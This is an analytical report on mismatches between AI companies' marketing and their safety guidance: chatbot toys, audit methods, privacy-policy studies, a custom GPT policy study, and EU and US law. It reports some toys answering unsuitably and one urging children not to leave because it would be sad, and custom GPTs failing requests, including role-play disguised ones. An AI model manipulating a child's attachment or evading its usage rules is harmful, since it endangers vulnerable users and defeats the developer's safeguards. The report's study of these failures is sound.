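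NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* reports that PIRG then used the platforms of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to build chatbots that behaved like a child's teddy bear. It took less than 15 minutes, according to Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*. Anthropic's question therefore did not stop PIRG from making a prototype. This is consistent with Anthropic's policy, which allows children's products with safeguards, but the question is only useful if Anthropic checks for those safeguards before the product goes on sale.

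If a sign-up form asked whether a product was for children, most toymakers would presumably answer truthfully, though a dishonest one could lie. A company that answered yes could be sent the rules for children's products and asked for its test results. The developers could fairly say that they had nothing to catch in PIRG's case, because it never sold its bears. Google has the weakest excuse, because it rules out services for under-18s and so has good reason to ask who the customers are.

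Gadget Review reports that more than 20 toys use ChatGPT. Some toymakers may be claiming this falsely, since the name helps sell toys and outsiders often can't check. OpenAI can verify the claim, at least for customers it knows are toymakers, and could publish a list of those it has approved.

### The Mattel partnership

In June 2025 OpenAI also announced a direct partnership with Mattel, the toymaker behind Barbie, Hot Wheels and Fisher-Price, to develop AI products based on Mattel's brands. By 20 November that year Mattel had not announced a product, and it said its first ones would not be for children under 13, according to NPR's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025).

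That age limit matches ChatGPT's, so the planned products would have been consistent with OpenAI's guidance. OpenAI's best-known toy partner, which has decades of experience making things for small children, set a more cautious limit than the smaller companies using OpenAI's models. OpenAI could have required those companies to set the same minimum age of 13.

Mattel had reason to be careful because it had withdrawn an earlier talking doll, Hello Barbie, after complaints about hacking and privacy. The doll, sold in 2015, sent a child's speech to a server and replied with the most suitable of thousands of prewritten lines. A toy built on a modern chatbot is harder to control because it composes a new answer each time.

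### Whether added filters are enough

Developers and toymakers can argue that a toy differs from ChatGPT because the toymaker can restrict the subjects it discusses, add software that blocks unsuitable answers, and give parents controls. Curio made part of this argument in Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026), saying that it accepted a "heightened responsibility" and had worked with an outside organization on children's online safety.

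PIRG's results partly support the argument. Grok and Miko 3 refused many questions that Kumma answered. If Grok was using an OpenAI model, as Curio's privacy policy suggests, the difference probably came from what each toymaker added. Kumma's better results in 2026 also show that a bad toy can improve. But the child's safety then depends heavily on the toymaker, which is a good reason for the developer to vet toymakers.

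Other tests are less encouraging. In January 2026, Common Sense Media's *AI Toys* (2026), a risk assessment by a children's media group, rated the overall risk of AI toys "unacceptable". The group had tested Miko 3, Bondu and Curio's Grem, using accounts set to ages 6 to 13. Carley's *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales* (2026) reports that more than a quarter of the responses were unsuitable for children. That share depends on what the testers asked, so it may not match the share in a child's ordinary conversations. It is still a high failure rate for products designed for children that already had filters.

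Topic filters also don't address children's attachment to a toy. Miko 3 refused to answer most of PIRG's awkward questions, but it sometimes discouraged researchers from leaving. When asked how it would feel if a researcher went away, it replied that it would be very sad. Miko also rewards children with virtual gems for playing every day. Nobody has long-term evidence yet on how such toys affect children's friendships, so a toymaker has little basis for claiming that its product is safe in this respect.

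Better evidence on filters would be fairly easy to produce. A toymaker could ask the toy and the unmodified model the same questions many times and publish how often each gave a harmful answer. The conversations would need to last an hour and use the language of real children. An outside laboratory should run the tests and would need to repeat them whenever the model changed. R.J. Cross of PIRG said in Fairplay's *100 experts and organizations urge transparency from AI toy companies* that "we have practically no idea" how companies test their toys before release.

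The claim that parents supervise the toy needs separate evidence, such as how many families turn on the parental controls and whether an adult is usually in the room. This claim may be the weaker half of the argument, because parents give children stuffed animals to play with alone.

### Legislation

California has gone furthest in restricting chatbots in toys. On 10 September 2026 the governor signed a law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), that bans making or selling any toy containing a "companion chatbot" until 1 January 2031. The ban starts on 1 January 2027, according to toynews-online.biz's *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026). The bill passed the state Senate unanimously and the Assembly by 74 votes to 1. Its supporters want to use the four years to write safety standards.

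The law defines a toy as something "designed, marketed, or manufactured" for play by children under 16. A seller who advertises a toy bear for three-year-olds therefore can't avoid the law by labelling it for ages 16 and over. A Mattel toy for ages 13 and up would probably be covered too if it contained a companion chatbot.

That condition may be the law's weak point. The law defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs, and the definition mentions the ability to "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". A company whose toy forgets each conversation could argue that the ban doesn't apply. When PIRG tested Miko 3, it remembered almost nothing from one question to the next, but it also described itself as the researcher's friend and companion. A court may have to decide whether the toy's poor memory matters more than how it describes itself.

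Retailers opposed the bill. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026), a submission from a free-market think tank, called it overly broad and said it would deny children potentially beneficial technology. The first complaint is fair, because the law bans toys that pass every test along with those that fail. The second is weaker because, although Murray and colleagues cite a study in which a chatbot helped primary school pupils learn English, the law covers physical toys and not teaching software. A four-year ban seems a reasonable way to allow time to find out whether the filters work, though the law would be better if it also required someone to test them.

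Federal action has been slower. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered OpenAI and six other companies to report how their chatbots may affect children and teenagers. The following month Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal announced the GUARD Act, a bill to ban companion chatbots for all minors. The campaign group Public Citizen says in *AI is not a Toy* that it has also drafted a model state bill to ban AI toys altogether.

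## How to audit a developer's materials against its guidance

Journalists, campaigners and security researchers found most of the gaps described so far by noticing something odd. This is a good way to find gaps, but it doesn't show how common they are, because people rarely write about product pages that match the guidance. An audit can estimate how common gaps are by checking a random sample of a developer's materials against its guidance. The procedure below borrows heavily from similar studies of thousands of privacy policies and hundreds of chatbots in OpenAI's store.

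1. Choose the product, the audience and the dates, and publish the plan before looking at any results.
2. Turn each piece of guidance into a rule that records who it addresses, what action it concerns, under what condition, and how strongly the developer worded it.
3. List all the promotional pages, videos, code repositories, customer stories and partner materials for the product, and draw a random sample from the list.
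4. Save a dated copy of the guidance and of every sampled item.
5. Pair each item with the rules that apply to it.
6. Have two people code each pair separately (that is, give it a label such as "direct contradiction"), and a third person settle their disagreements.
7. Run the sample code, and install the product afresh to record its default settings.
8. Send the findings to the developer and ask for a reply.
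9. Publish the rate for each kind of gap, with the number of pairs behind it.

### Writing the rules

Some of the guidance from earlier cases would look like this:

| Who | Action | Condition | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police using Rekognition | Consider a face match | Similarity of at least 99%, plus human review | Recommended |
| Programmers writing MCP servers | Check the inputs to every tool | Always | Required |
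| Cowork users | Schedule a task that sends messages | Never | Advised against |
| Consumer Copilot users | Rely on its answers | Not for "important advice" | Advised against |

Coders need the condition to find dropped caveats. Recording the strength lets readers see whether an item ignored a requirement or only a suggestion.

The Copilot rule is too vague to use as it stands. The auditors should decide what counts as important advice before they look at any advertisements, or they will be tempted to fit the definition to what they find. They could write down that advice about health, money and legal rights counts and that recipes do not. If a rule has two reasonable readings, they can code the pairs under both and publish both rates.

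### Collecting and pairing the material

If a developer has 20 product pages and 500 customer stories, a simple random sample will consist almost entirely of customer stories. It is better to sample each type of material separately and then weight the results by how common each type is. Auditors might also publish a rate weighted by audience, since a launch event with millions of viewers matters more than a customer story that almost nobody opened. If they find a striking example outside the sample, they can describe it but not count it in the rate.

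Auditors need to save copies because pages can change or be taken down. Amazon's blog post for police no longer opens, and the surviving copies of Anthropic's Cowork page don't show exactly when the warning about financial documents disappeared. A good record includes the full page, a screenshot, the time, the exact version of any code, and a hash, which is a short string calculated from a file. The hash changes if anyone alters a single character of the file. Auditors can also deposit a copy with a public archive so that the developer doesn't have to take their word for what the page contained.

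The final rate depends heavily on which items are paired with which rules. Fifty items and 30 rules make 1,500 possible pairs, most of them pointless, such as a page about spreadsheets and a rule about medical images. Counting them all would make any developer look too good, while pairing an item with a rule only when something already looks wrong would make any developer look too bad. It is probably fairest for someone other than the coders to pair items and rules by subject alone, and only where the product, audience and time match.

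### Running the code and asking for a reply

Auditors should run each sample as the developer's instructions describe, on a machine with nothing valuable on it, and record the values the software actually uses. Reading the code is not enough, as the misread threshold in Amazon's sample for police showed.

The auditors should then send the developer each finding, with the pages and dates, and set a deadline for a response. NHTSA gave Tesla a chance to respond when it compared the company's posts with its manual. A developer may know that a page was out of date or that a partner's contract contained the missing condition. The auditors should recode the pair if the reply corrects a fact. If the developer only argues that nobody should take its warnings literally, the auditors should publish that argument and keep the original coding.

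### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a company sells an AI assistant to small businesses. Auditors sample 50 of its promotional items and match them with passages from its safety guidance, which produces 200 pairs. For simplicity, two coders decide only whether each pair is a direct contradiction.

| | Coder B: contradiction | Coder B: no contradiction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: contradiction | 24 | 8 | 32 |
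| Coder A: no contradiction | 8 | 160 | 168 |
| Total | 32 | 168 | 200 |

The coders agreed on 184 of the 200 pairs (24 + 160), or 92%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a coder who marked every pair "no contradiction" without reading it would still agree with a careful colleague on 168 pairs, or 84%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by luck. Each coder called 16% of the pairs contradictions. Two people labelling pairs at random at that rate would agree this often:

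(0.16 × 0.16) + (0.84 × 0.84) ≈ 0.731

Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the coders achieved:

(0.92 − 0.731) / (1 − 0.731) ≈ 0.70

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers usually regard 0.70 as fairly good, though any cut-off is a convention. At least one coder called 40 of the pairs a contradiction, and both coders agreed on 24 of those (60%), which shows that these pairs were hard to judge.

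A third person then reviews the 16 disputed pairs and upholds four as contradictions. The company's reply doesn't change any of the classifications, so the audit finds 28 contradictions in 200 pairs, or 14%.

Another random sample would have given a slightly different rate, so the auditors also publish a 95% interval. If they repeated the sampling many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would include the true rate. One standard formula, Wilson's, uses the rate *p*, the number of pairs *n*, and *z* = 1.96:

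(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With *p* = 0.14 and *n* = 200, the interval runs from 9.9% to 19.5%, or about 10% to 20%.

The interval accounts only for sampling error. The rate would have been 12% if the third person had rejected all 16 disputed pairs and 20% if they had upheld them all. Judgement therefore affects the rate nearly as much as sampling error does, which is a good reason to publish the disputed pairs.

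The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent, but each item in this example contributed an average of four pairs, and a carelessly written page may break several rules at once. If the results for pairs from the same item have a correlation of 0.2, the 200 pairs carry about as much information as 200 / (1 + 3 × 0.2) = 125 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 9% to 21%.

Finally, if the 28 contradictions came from 19 of the 50 items, the auditors could truthfully report a contradiction in either 14% of pairs or 38% of promotional items. They should give both figures, because critics and the company will each quote the one that favors their side.

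### A false alarm: Copilot's "entertainment purposes only" clause

Carefully pairing materials with guidance would have prevented some of the confusion over Microsoft's Copilot terms in April 2026. The "entertainment purposes only" clause spread on social media over a weekend, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft dismisses a trending Bing-era disclaimer*. Many people thought it described everything Microsoft sells under the Copilot name.

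The clearest example is The Next Web's headline, *Microsoft calls Copilot ‘entertainment only’ while charging $30 a month for it* (2026). The $30 is the monthly price per user of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business product, which the clause does not cover. The article said so, but people who saw only the headline would have believed that the clause covered it. Thurrott's *Are You Not Entertained?* similarly went from discussing the clause to discussing the more than 100 products and services that carry the Copilot name.

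Office Watch's *Microsoft Calls Copilot “Entertainment Only” While Selling It as a Productivity Tool* did better by explaining that the clause appeared only in the terms for individuals and that businesses have separate contracts. But it still called the clause a "huge contradiction", partly because Microsoft charges so much for Microsoft 365 Copilot.

An audit would have excluded this pair before it reached the coders, because the product and the audience both differ. The consumer health features that Microsoft announced in October 2025 do match the clause, but they attracted much less attention than the $30 subscription.

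The mistake is easy to make because, as Office Watch noticed, Microsoft headed the page simply "Microsoft Copilot Terms of Use", with the word "individuals" only in the web address. The scope of the terms is also complicated, so a coder might have to check one app at a time. Microsoft wrote that the terms cover conversations with Copilot "through other Microsoft apps and websites" but not Microsoft 365 Copilot, unless a particular app or service adopts them. Personal and family subscriptions to Microsoft 365 have a separate licence, but the Copilot terms prevail if the two conflict.

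Microsoft called the wording a leftover from Bing and promised to change it. ITPro's *'That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today'* gives this explanation some support. Versions of the terms going back to 2023 described the services as "for entertainment purposes", but not in the same sentence, and the passage ITPro quoted lacked the word "only". Microsoft apparently strengthened an old disclaimer, probably in the October 2025 rewrite, so the phrase was not just a leftover.

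An auditor checking whether Microsoft kept its promise could be misled by a mislabeled archive. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, has a file called "Microsoft Copilot Terms of Service", but the source address in the record belongs to the Microsoft Services Agreement, the general contract for Microsoft's consumer services. ConductAtlas had saved and hashed the document properly, but under the wrong name. Its *Change record* (2026) lists only one change in August 2026, from "Xbox" to "XBOX". An auditor who relied on the file's name might conclude from this that the entertainment clause had survived.

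Its later copy, in ConductAtlas' *Microsoft Copilot Terms of Service*, has the same problem. The September changes cover topics such as reward points and the end of the Cortana assistant. One of them replaced a reference to Copilot terms hosted by Bing with one to terms hosted by Microsoft, which fits the company's account of the clause's origins. Neither record shows whether the clause itself changed.

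The distinction between the two products may not last. The Israeli news site ynet reported in September 2026 that Microsoft would merge consumer Copilot into the business product. If that happens, a pair that only seemed to conflict in April could become a real contradiction, depending on which terms Microsoft keeps.

### Comparing privacy policies at scale

Privacy researchers faced a similar problem years earlier. App developers publish promises about personal data, and there are too many apps to check by hand.

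*PolicyLint* (Andow, Mahmud and colleagues, 2019) describes software that finds privacy policies that contradict themselves. The software breaks each relevant sentence into four parts: who acts, what they do, what data it concerns, and who receives the data. "We share personal information with advertisers" becomes (we, share, personal information, advertisers). The software also uses phrases like "demographic information, such as your age" to identify when one kind of data belongs to another. It can therefore detect the contradiction in a recipe app's policy, where the company denied collecting any personally identifiable information but later said it might collect email addresses.

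Two statements contradict each other if one denies a broad practice and the other admits a specific case of it. A developer that forbids all medical use, for example, contradicts itself by advertising a symptom checker. Admitting a broad practice and denying a specific case only creates an exception, as in "We collect personal information. We do not collect your name." A developer can therefore allow business use in general and still forbid tenant screening.

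Andow and colleagues ran PolicyLint on the policies of 11,430 popular Android apps and found logical contradictions in 14.2% of them. They then read 510 of the 9,906 contradictions it flagged and found 14 mistakes, a precision of 97.3%. The precision is probably somewhat different for the contradictions they didn't read, because they chose particular categories and began with the most popular apps. They also designed the software to avoid false alarms even if it missed some contradictions, so 14.2% may be too low.

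While checking one group of contradictions, the researchers found 59 policies that came from three templates, so the results were far from independent. Anyone auditing AI developers should expect the same problem, since companies reuse sample code and marketing text.

Andow and colleagues also reached 244 app vendors by email to ask for a response, and 11 replied. Three corrected their policies. Another argued that an email address is personal information only if it contains something identifying, such as the person's name. Four said the researchers had read an old version of the policy, and in three of those cases the current version no longer contained the contradiction. When so few vendors reply, silence is not an admission, but the replies that did come were useful.

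PolicyLint can't interpret conditions or a company's purposes for collecting data. An equivalent tool for AI guidance could find direct contradictions, but it would miss most cases where a developer's materials omit a caveat.

The same team's next tool, PoliCheck, compared policies with what apps actually did. For Andow, Mahmud and colleagues (2020), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, the evidence came from running 13,796 Android apps and recording 45,603 data flows. A data flow is a type of data and the company that receives it. PoliCheck put each flow into one of five groups:

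| Disclosure | What the policy contains |
|---|---|
| Clear | A statement naming the data and the recipient |
| Vague | Only broad terms, such as "third parties" |
| Omitted | Nothing about the flow |
| Incorrect | A denial that the flow happens |
| Ambiguous | Statements that conflict with each other |

The policy for a game based on the Furby toy contained an incorrect disclosure. It stated that the app did not send the device ID to anyone, but the app sent a device identifier to Unity, the company that makes its game engine.

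Up to 42.4% of the apps either failed to disclose a data flow or disclosed it incorrectly, but only 5.2% collected or shared a type of data that their policies explicitly denied collecting or sharing. The larger figure combines omissions with false statements. An AI audit should report dropped caveats separately from direct contradictions.

PoliCheck also checked who received the data, which earlier tools had ignored. Without this check, it would have wrongly cleared up to 38.4% of the apps, for instance by treating "we collect your device ID" as permission for an advertiser to collect it too. In the Copilot confusion, people made the reverse mistake by applying a statement to an audience it wasn't meant for and finding a problem that didn't exist.

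Testing software by running it can miss data flows, because testers may never reach the screens that trigger them. PoliCheck had this limitation, but it was unlikely to report flows that didn't exist, because it counted only data that the apps actually sent.

*On The Ridiculousness of Notice and Consent* (2019) describes another behavioural test, which found 9,424 apps that sent personal identifiers without standard encryption. Of those apps, 28.4% (about 2,700) claimed to protect data in transit, a claim that a simple test could disprove.

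Perhaps the closest parallel to comparing a manual with an advertisement is a study of Apple's App Store, where developers publish both a long privacy policy and a short privacy label. Ali, Balash and colleagues (2023) compared the two for 515,920 apps, using software to read the policies. They estimated that the policies of 287,000 apps, give or take 196,000, indicated more collection of data linked to users than the labels did. That is a share anywhere from about 18% to 94%. The likely cause of such a wide range is the software's errors in reading the policies, because a sample of half a million apps is too large for chance to explain it. Two people reading 200 pairs of policies and labels would produce a much more useful estimate.

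### Custom GPTs and OpenAI's usage policies

The study closest to an audit of an AI developer examined custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up with written instructions and can publish in OpenAI's GPT Store. OpenAI reviews each one before publication. Its store policies banned GPTs "dedicated to fostering romantic companionship", but a search for "girlfriend" returned many of them.

Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Chatbots*, automated the whole check. Their software searched the store for words such as "girlfriend", "hacker" and "homework" and collected 821 GPTs, of which it could fully test 782. It sent each one five direct requests that might lead it to break a rule. OpenAI's GPT-4o then judged the answers, and a GPT failed if any of its five answers broke the rule.

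| Group | Share that failed |
|---|---|
| Romantic | 98.0% |
| Academic | About two-thirds |
| Cybersecurity | 7.4% |
| All 782 | 58.7% |

The overall figure of 58.7% depends on the search words and on how many GPTs came from each group, so it is not an estimate for the whole store. OECD's *Over Half of Custom ChatGPT Assistants Violate OpenAI Policies, Study Finds* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, omits this qualification and applies the figure to custom ChatGPT assistants generally.

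The results also depend on how the researchers interpreted the rules. OpenAI's policies were short and vague, so Rodriguez and colleagues rightly wrote detailed criteria for each, but some of these were stricter than the originals. OpenAI banned GPTs dedicated to romance, but the researchers failed any GPT that engaged in romantic role-play when asked. They also failed GPTs that completed an assignment, under OpenAI's rule against academic dishonesty, although many people ask for a sample essay without intending to hand it in.

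When the researchers sent the same requests to ordinary ChatGPT, its responses got the same verdict as the custom version's about 93% of the time. They reasonably concluded that most violations came from OpenAI's underlying models. The match may also mean that OpenAI never understood its rules as strictly as the researchers did.

Their check on human agreement is the most useful part for other auditors. Three of the researchers separately labelled 30 exchanges, and they measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works for more than two people. Alpha was high for direct requests, at 0.826. For deceptive requests, which hid the forbidden task in a story or role-play, it was only 0.126, little better than chance. They sensibly dropped the deceptive requests from the main study.

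The evidence for GPT-4o as a judge is thinner because it comes from only 40 exchanges, all labelled by one person. GPT-4o scored 0.975 on F1, which combines the share of flagged violations that were real with the share of real violations that were flagged. Its accuracy was also 0.975, or 39 out of 40, but with such a small sample, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 87% to nearly 100%.

Small errors also add up when one bad answer out of five is enough to fail. If the judge wrongly condemned 2.5% of acceptable answers, it would fail about 12% of GPTs that had done nothing wrong:

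1 − 0.975⁵ ≈ 0.12

The true error rate was probably lower than that, at least for cybersecurity, because the judge failed only 7.4% of those GPTs in total.

Rodriguez and colleagues sent their evidence to OpenAI. Five days later, OpenAI thanked them and asked them to report each GPT through a public form, which was impractical for hundreds of GPTs. About two weeks after that, seven of the reported GPTs were gone from the store. The requests and the judging had cost $10.06 in total, or about a cent per GPT, so OpenAI could easily afford to run such checks itself.

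### Language models as coders

GPT-4o is old by late-2026 standards, and newer models would probably make fewer mistakes. But better models don't solve the problem with the deceptive requests, because the humans disagreed about the right answer on those.

Researchers have continued to use models for this kind of reading. The privacy tool from *PoliGraph* (Cui, Trimananda and colleagues, 2022) extracts more from policies in a version that prompts a language model than in the version based on older techniques. *PASTA* (2026) describes a system that compares AI products' documentation with several laws at once, including the EU's AI Act. Its results were "directionally consistent" with legal experts' reasoning, which is encouraging but much weaker evidence than a measured error rate.

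Of the 2026 work, *Do No Harm?*, a study of medical GPTs, is the most relevant to promotional material. It used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to score each GPT's name, description and suggested opening questions, which its maker uses to attract users, against OpenAI's usage policies. The researchers complained that OpenAI prohibited medical advice without making clear whether a disclaimer would make it acceptable, so they wrote more specific criteria. They flagged GPTs using a cut-off score of 0.45, which they chose from the way the model's scores clustered rather than from a doctor's or lawyer's judgment.

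*Beyond Single-Policy* (2026) tested chatbots on situations where several of an organization's policies apply together. The answers were hard to judge even for strong annotators, and the estimated error rates differed between families of judge models. An auditor should therefore use judge models from at least two developers. A company's own model probably shouldn't be the only judge of that company, as GPT-4o was in the custom GPT study.

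The best use of a model is probably to read everything once, with people checking a random sample of both the pairs it flags and the pairs it clears. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a model reads 5,000 pairs and flags 600. People check 200 of the flagged pairs and find that 75% are real gaps. They also check 200 of the 4,400 cleared pairs and find that 3% are real gaps. The estimated total is:

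(600 × 0.75) + (4,400 × 0.03) = 450 + 132 = 582

The rate is then about 12%. The model missed nearly a quarter of the gaps, although it was right about 97% of the pairs it cleared. Auditors who checked only the flagged pairs would not have found the missed gaps.

### What an audit can miss

Much sales material is private. Microsoft's slide suggesting DALL-E for battlefield software came from a seminar, so a sample of Microsoft's website would have missed it. Auditors can use public-records requests to obtain presentations made to government agencies, but not those made to private companies. Salespeople may well make bolder claims in private than their employer makes in public, so an audit should state that its rate covers only public material.

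Companies probably delete embarrassing web pages more often than dull ones, because they have more reason to. If so, an audit that samples today's website will find too few gaps between last year's material and the guidance. Auditors can reduce this problem by sampling from old site maps in public archives, and they should report how many of the sampled pages no longer opened.

Comparing companies by how often they contradict their own guidance could reward the one with worse guidance, because a company that only says "use responsibly" gives auditors little to check. Anthropic's more specific guidance put it at a disadvantage against OpenAI when both suggested using an agent on budget files. Publishing the share of each company's guidance that was too vague to turn into rules would show which companies may have benefited from vagueness.

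Random sampling stops auditors from choosing only striking examples, but they still choose which product to audit, and they will naturally pick one that already looks suspicious. Readers can infer little from a 14% rate for such a product about the developer's other products, let alone the industry. Auditors could also pick the product at random from a list they publish in advance. They would then have to publish every audit, including those that find almost nothing.

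## What the law does when marketing and warnings conflict

Neither the United States nor the European Union has a general rule that a company's advertising must match its safety guidance, so a mismatch isn't necessarily illegal. But it can move a product into a more strictly regulated category, make an advertisement deceptive, or weaken the company's defence after an injury. California can also fine large AI developers for false statements about catastrophic risk, though it doesn't seem to have done so yet.

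### Intended purpose

Many safety laws cover only products intended for certain uses, and regulators don't have to accept the maker's disclaimer about what those uses are. Under the EU's AI Act, "high-risk" systems carry the heaviest duties short of a ban. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose. According to the European Commission's *Article 3*, that is the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, its "promotional or sales materials and statements" and its technical documentation. (The provider is roughly the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name.)

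American rules for medical devices are similar. Under 21 CFR 801.4, *Meaning of intended uses*, a device's intended use is defined by the seller's "objective intent", which regulators can infer from "labeling claims, advertising matter, or oral or written statements". A remark at a launch event is an oral statement, so OpenAI's terms excluding diagnosis and treatment might not protect the company if its executives kept promoting ChatGPT for diagnosis.

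Courts have long applied the same idea to drugs. In 1969 a federal appeals court ruled that Sudden Change, a face lotion made mostly of water and a protein from cows, was a drug because its advertisements promised a "face lift without surgery". The same lotion could have stayed a cosmetic with more modest advertising.

### How an advertisement could make an AI product high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, explain how this would work for AI. Suppose a company sells a general office assistant in Europe and its terms of service forbid using it for hiring. Its product page has a customer story about a recruiter who used the assistant to rank 400 job applicants. A regulator could reason as follows:

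1. The terms, the product page and the technical documentation all count as evidence of the intended purpose.
2. The customer story shows the assistant sorting job applications. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use.
3. The ban in the terms doesn't cancel the story. Under the draft guidelines, a bare exclusion is "insufficient" if the provider's "overall presentation, examples, or product positioning" promote the excluded use.
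4. No exception applies. The Act exempts some systems that do minor tasks, but not those that profile people, as ranking applicants normally would.
5. The assistant is therefore high-risk. The company must manage and document its risks, allow for human oversight and assess its compliance before selling it. Breaking these rules can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

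The company could probably avoid all this by deleting the customer story and keeping the rest of its marketing consistent with its terms. That is much cheaper than complying, so the rule may lead companies to change their advertisements more often than their products.

Under the draft guidelines, the Commission would also count high-risk uses as intended if a company presents its system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude them. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as in effect a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk. This part of the guidelines seems weaker than the part on disclaimers, because the Act refers to uses "specified" in the provider's materials, and it is hard to argue that a company specified hiring if it never mentioned it. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. The Commission planned to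 adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026).

A partner that resells a general assistant for use in hiring may change the assistant's intended purpose through its marketing, and could then take on the provider's legal duties. This would be sensible if the developer had consistently forbidden that use and the reseller advertised it anyway.

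No regulator has tested these arguments, because the high-risk rules don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives these dates:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on the first prohibited practices |
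| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and enforcement |
| 2 December 2026 | Further bans, including on "nudification" apps |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

Most systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start will be covered only if their design later changes significantly. A company could argue that a new advertisement for an old product is not a change of design.

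### Deception and the overall impression

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in the United States. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said in a 1983 policy statement that it looks for a claim or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. It judges an advertisement by its "net impression", meaning what people take from the whole advertisement. The FTC warned that "fine print may be insufficient to correct a misleading representation".

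A federal appeals court applied this test in 2006 to a company that had mailed cheques for about $3.50. Small print on the back disclosed that anyone who cashed one was agreeing to pay for a monthly internet service. About 225,000 people and small businesses cashed the cheques, and fewer than 1% of them ever used the service. The court found the mailing deceptive even though the small print was accurate.

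By the same reasoning, a sentence in the terms of service is unlikely to correct a misleading launch video, but a condition stated clearly in the video might. The California judge in the Tesla case took a similar approach to the name "Full Self-Driving", which Tesla had published alongside a disclaimer.

The FTC has used section 5 against exaggerated claims for AI. In April 2025 it accused Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, of advertising 98% accuracy when independent testing had found 53% on general writing, barely better than chance. According to the FTC, the underlying model was built for academic writing, but Workado promoted the tool for a much wider range of text. The final order, in August 2025, barred the company from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence. The case resembles those in which marketing omits a caveat that appears in the developer's own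 documentation, but the FTC didn't need such a contradiction to bring it.

States have their own consumer laws. In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarizes patients' records for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals were using it, according to the Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation*. Cozen O'Connor's *Generative AI Healthcare Company Settles with Texas AG* explains that the state alleged Pieces had inaccurately advertised an error rate of under 1 in 100,000 for "hallucinations", statements the software had made up.

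A rate that low is hard to demonstrate. By the 3/*n* rule of thumb, Pieces would have needed to check about 300,000 independent summaries without finding one such error:

3 / 300,000 = 1 / 100,000

Healthcare Dive reported that Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its figure. The company also said the state's press release "misrepresents" the agreement, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. Because the case settled, no court decided who was right.

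Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* notes that Pieces paid nothing but accepted stricter marketing requirements. If it advertises an accuracy figure, it must explain what the figure means and how it was calculated, or have an independent auditor support the claim. It must also tell customers about known harmful uses of its products. These are good terms because the hospitals that see the sales claims also get the safety information.

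### When promotion cancels a warning

American product liability law has a doctrine that applies unusually well to gaps between a developer's marketing and its safety guidance. In *Stevens v. Parke, Davis & Co* (1973), the Supreme Court of California held that even an adequate warning may be "eroded or even nullified by overpromotion".

Phyllis Stevens, a 38-year-old mother of three, had lung surgery in September 1964. Her doctor prescribed Chloromycetin six times that autumn. The antibiotic, made by Parke, Davis, could stop bone marrow from making blood cells. This happened to Stevens, and she died in December 1965.

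Parke, Davis put the warnings that the Food and Drug Administration required on its labels and wrote to doctors about the danger. But its salesmen promoted the drug to doctors in person without mentioning the danger aloud. The company gave away calendars and rulers printed with the drug's name, ran full-page advertisements without warnings, and left the side effects out of the 1962 edition of a reference book that doctors relied on. One letter told salesmen that the agency had cleared the drug with "no restrictions" on the range of diseases it could treat.

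Parke, Davis's best argument was that the doctor, who testified that he knew about the danger, had caused the death by his own carelessness. The court rejected this for two reasons. The jury could infer that years of promotion had influenced him, "consciously or subconsciously", whatever he said in court. And a doctor who prescribed the drug too readily despite knowing the risk was doing what the promotion encouraged. The court reinstated the jury's award of $400,000, which the trial judge had tried to cut to about $65,000.

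This reasoning would help someone injured after following an AI company's advertisement instead of its written advice, because the company could no longer win simply by pointing to the warning. However, the doctrine developed around prescription drugs, where a doctor stands between the maker and the patient, and American courts are still deciding when software counts as a product. The Tesla verdict in Miami is a closer modern parallel, though it wasn't only about marketing.

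The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Products placed on the market earlier stay under rules from 1985. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

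Courts must consider the product's presentation when they decide what people were entitled to expect. The directive mentions labelling and instructions in particular, but European lawyers have generally understood presentation to include advertising. An advertisement that shows an agent working safely unattended could therefore raise the standard the agent has to meet. The directive's introductory text adds that a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and companies can't use a contract to exclude their liability to an injured person.

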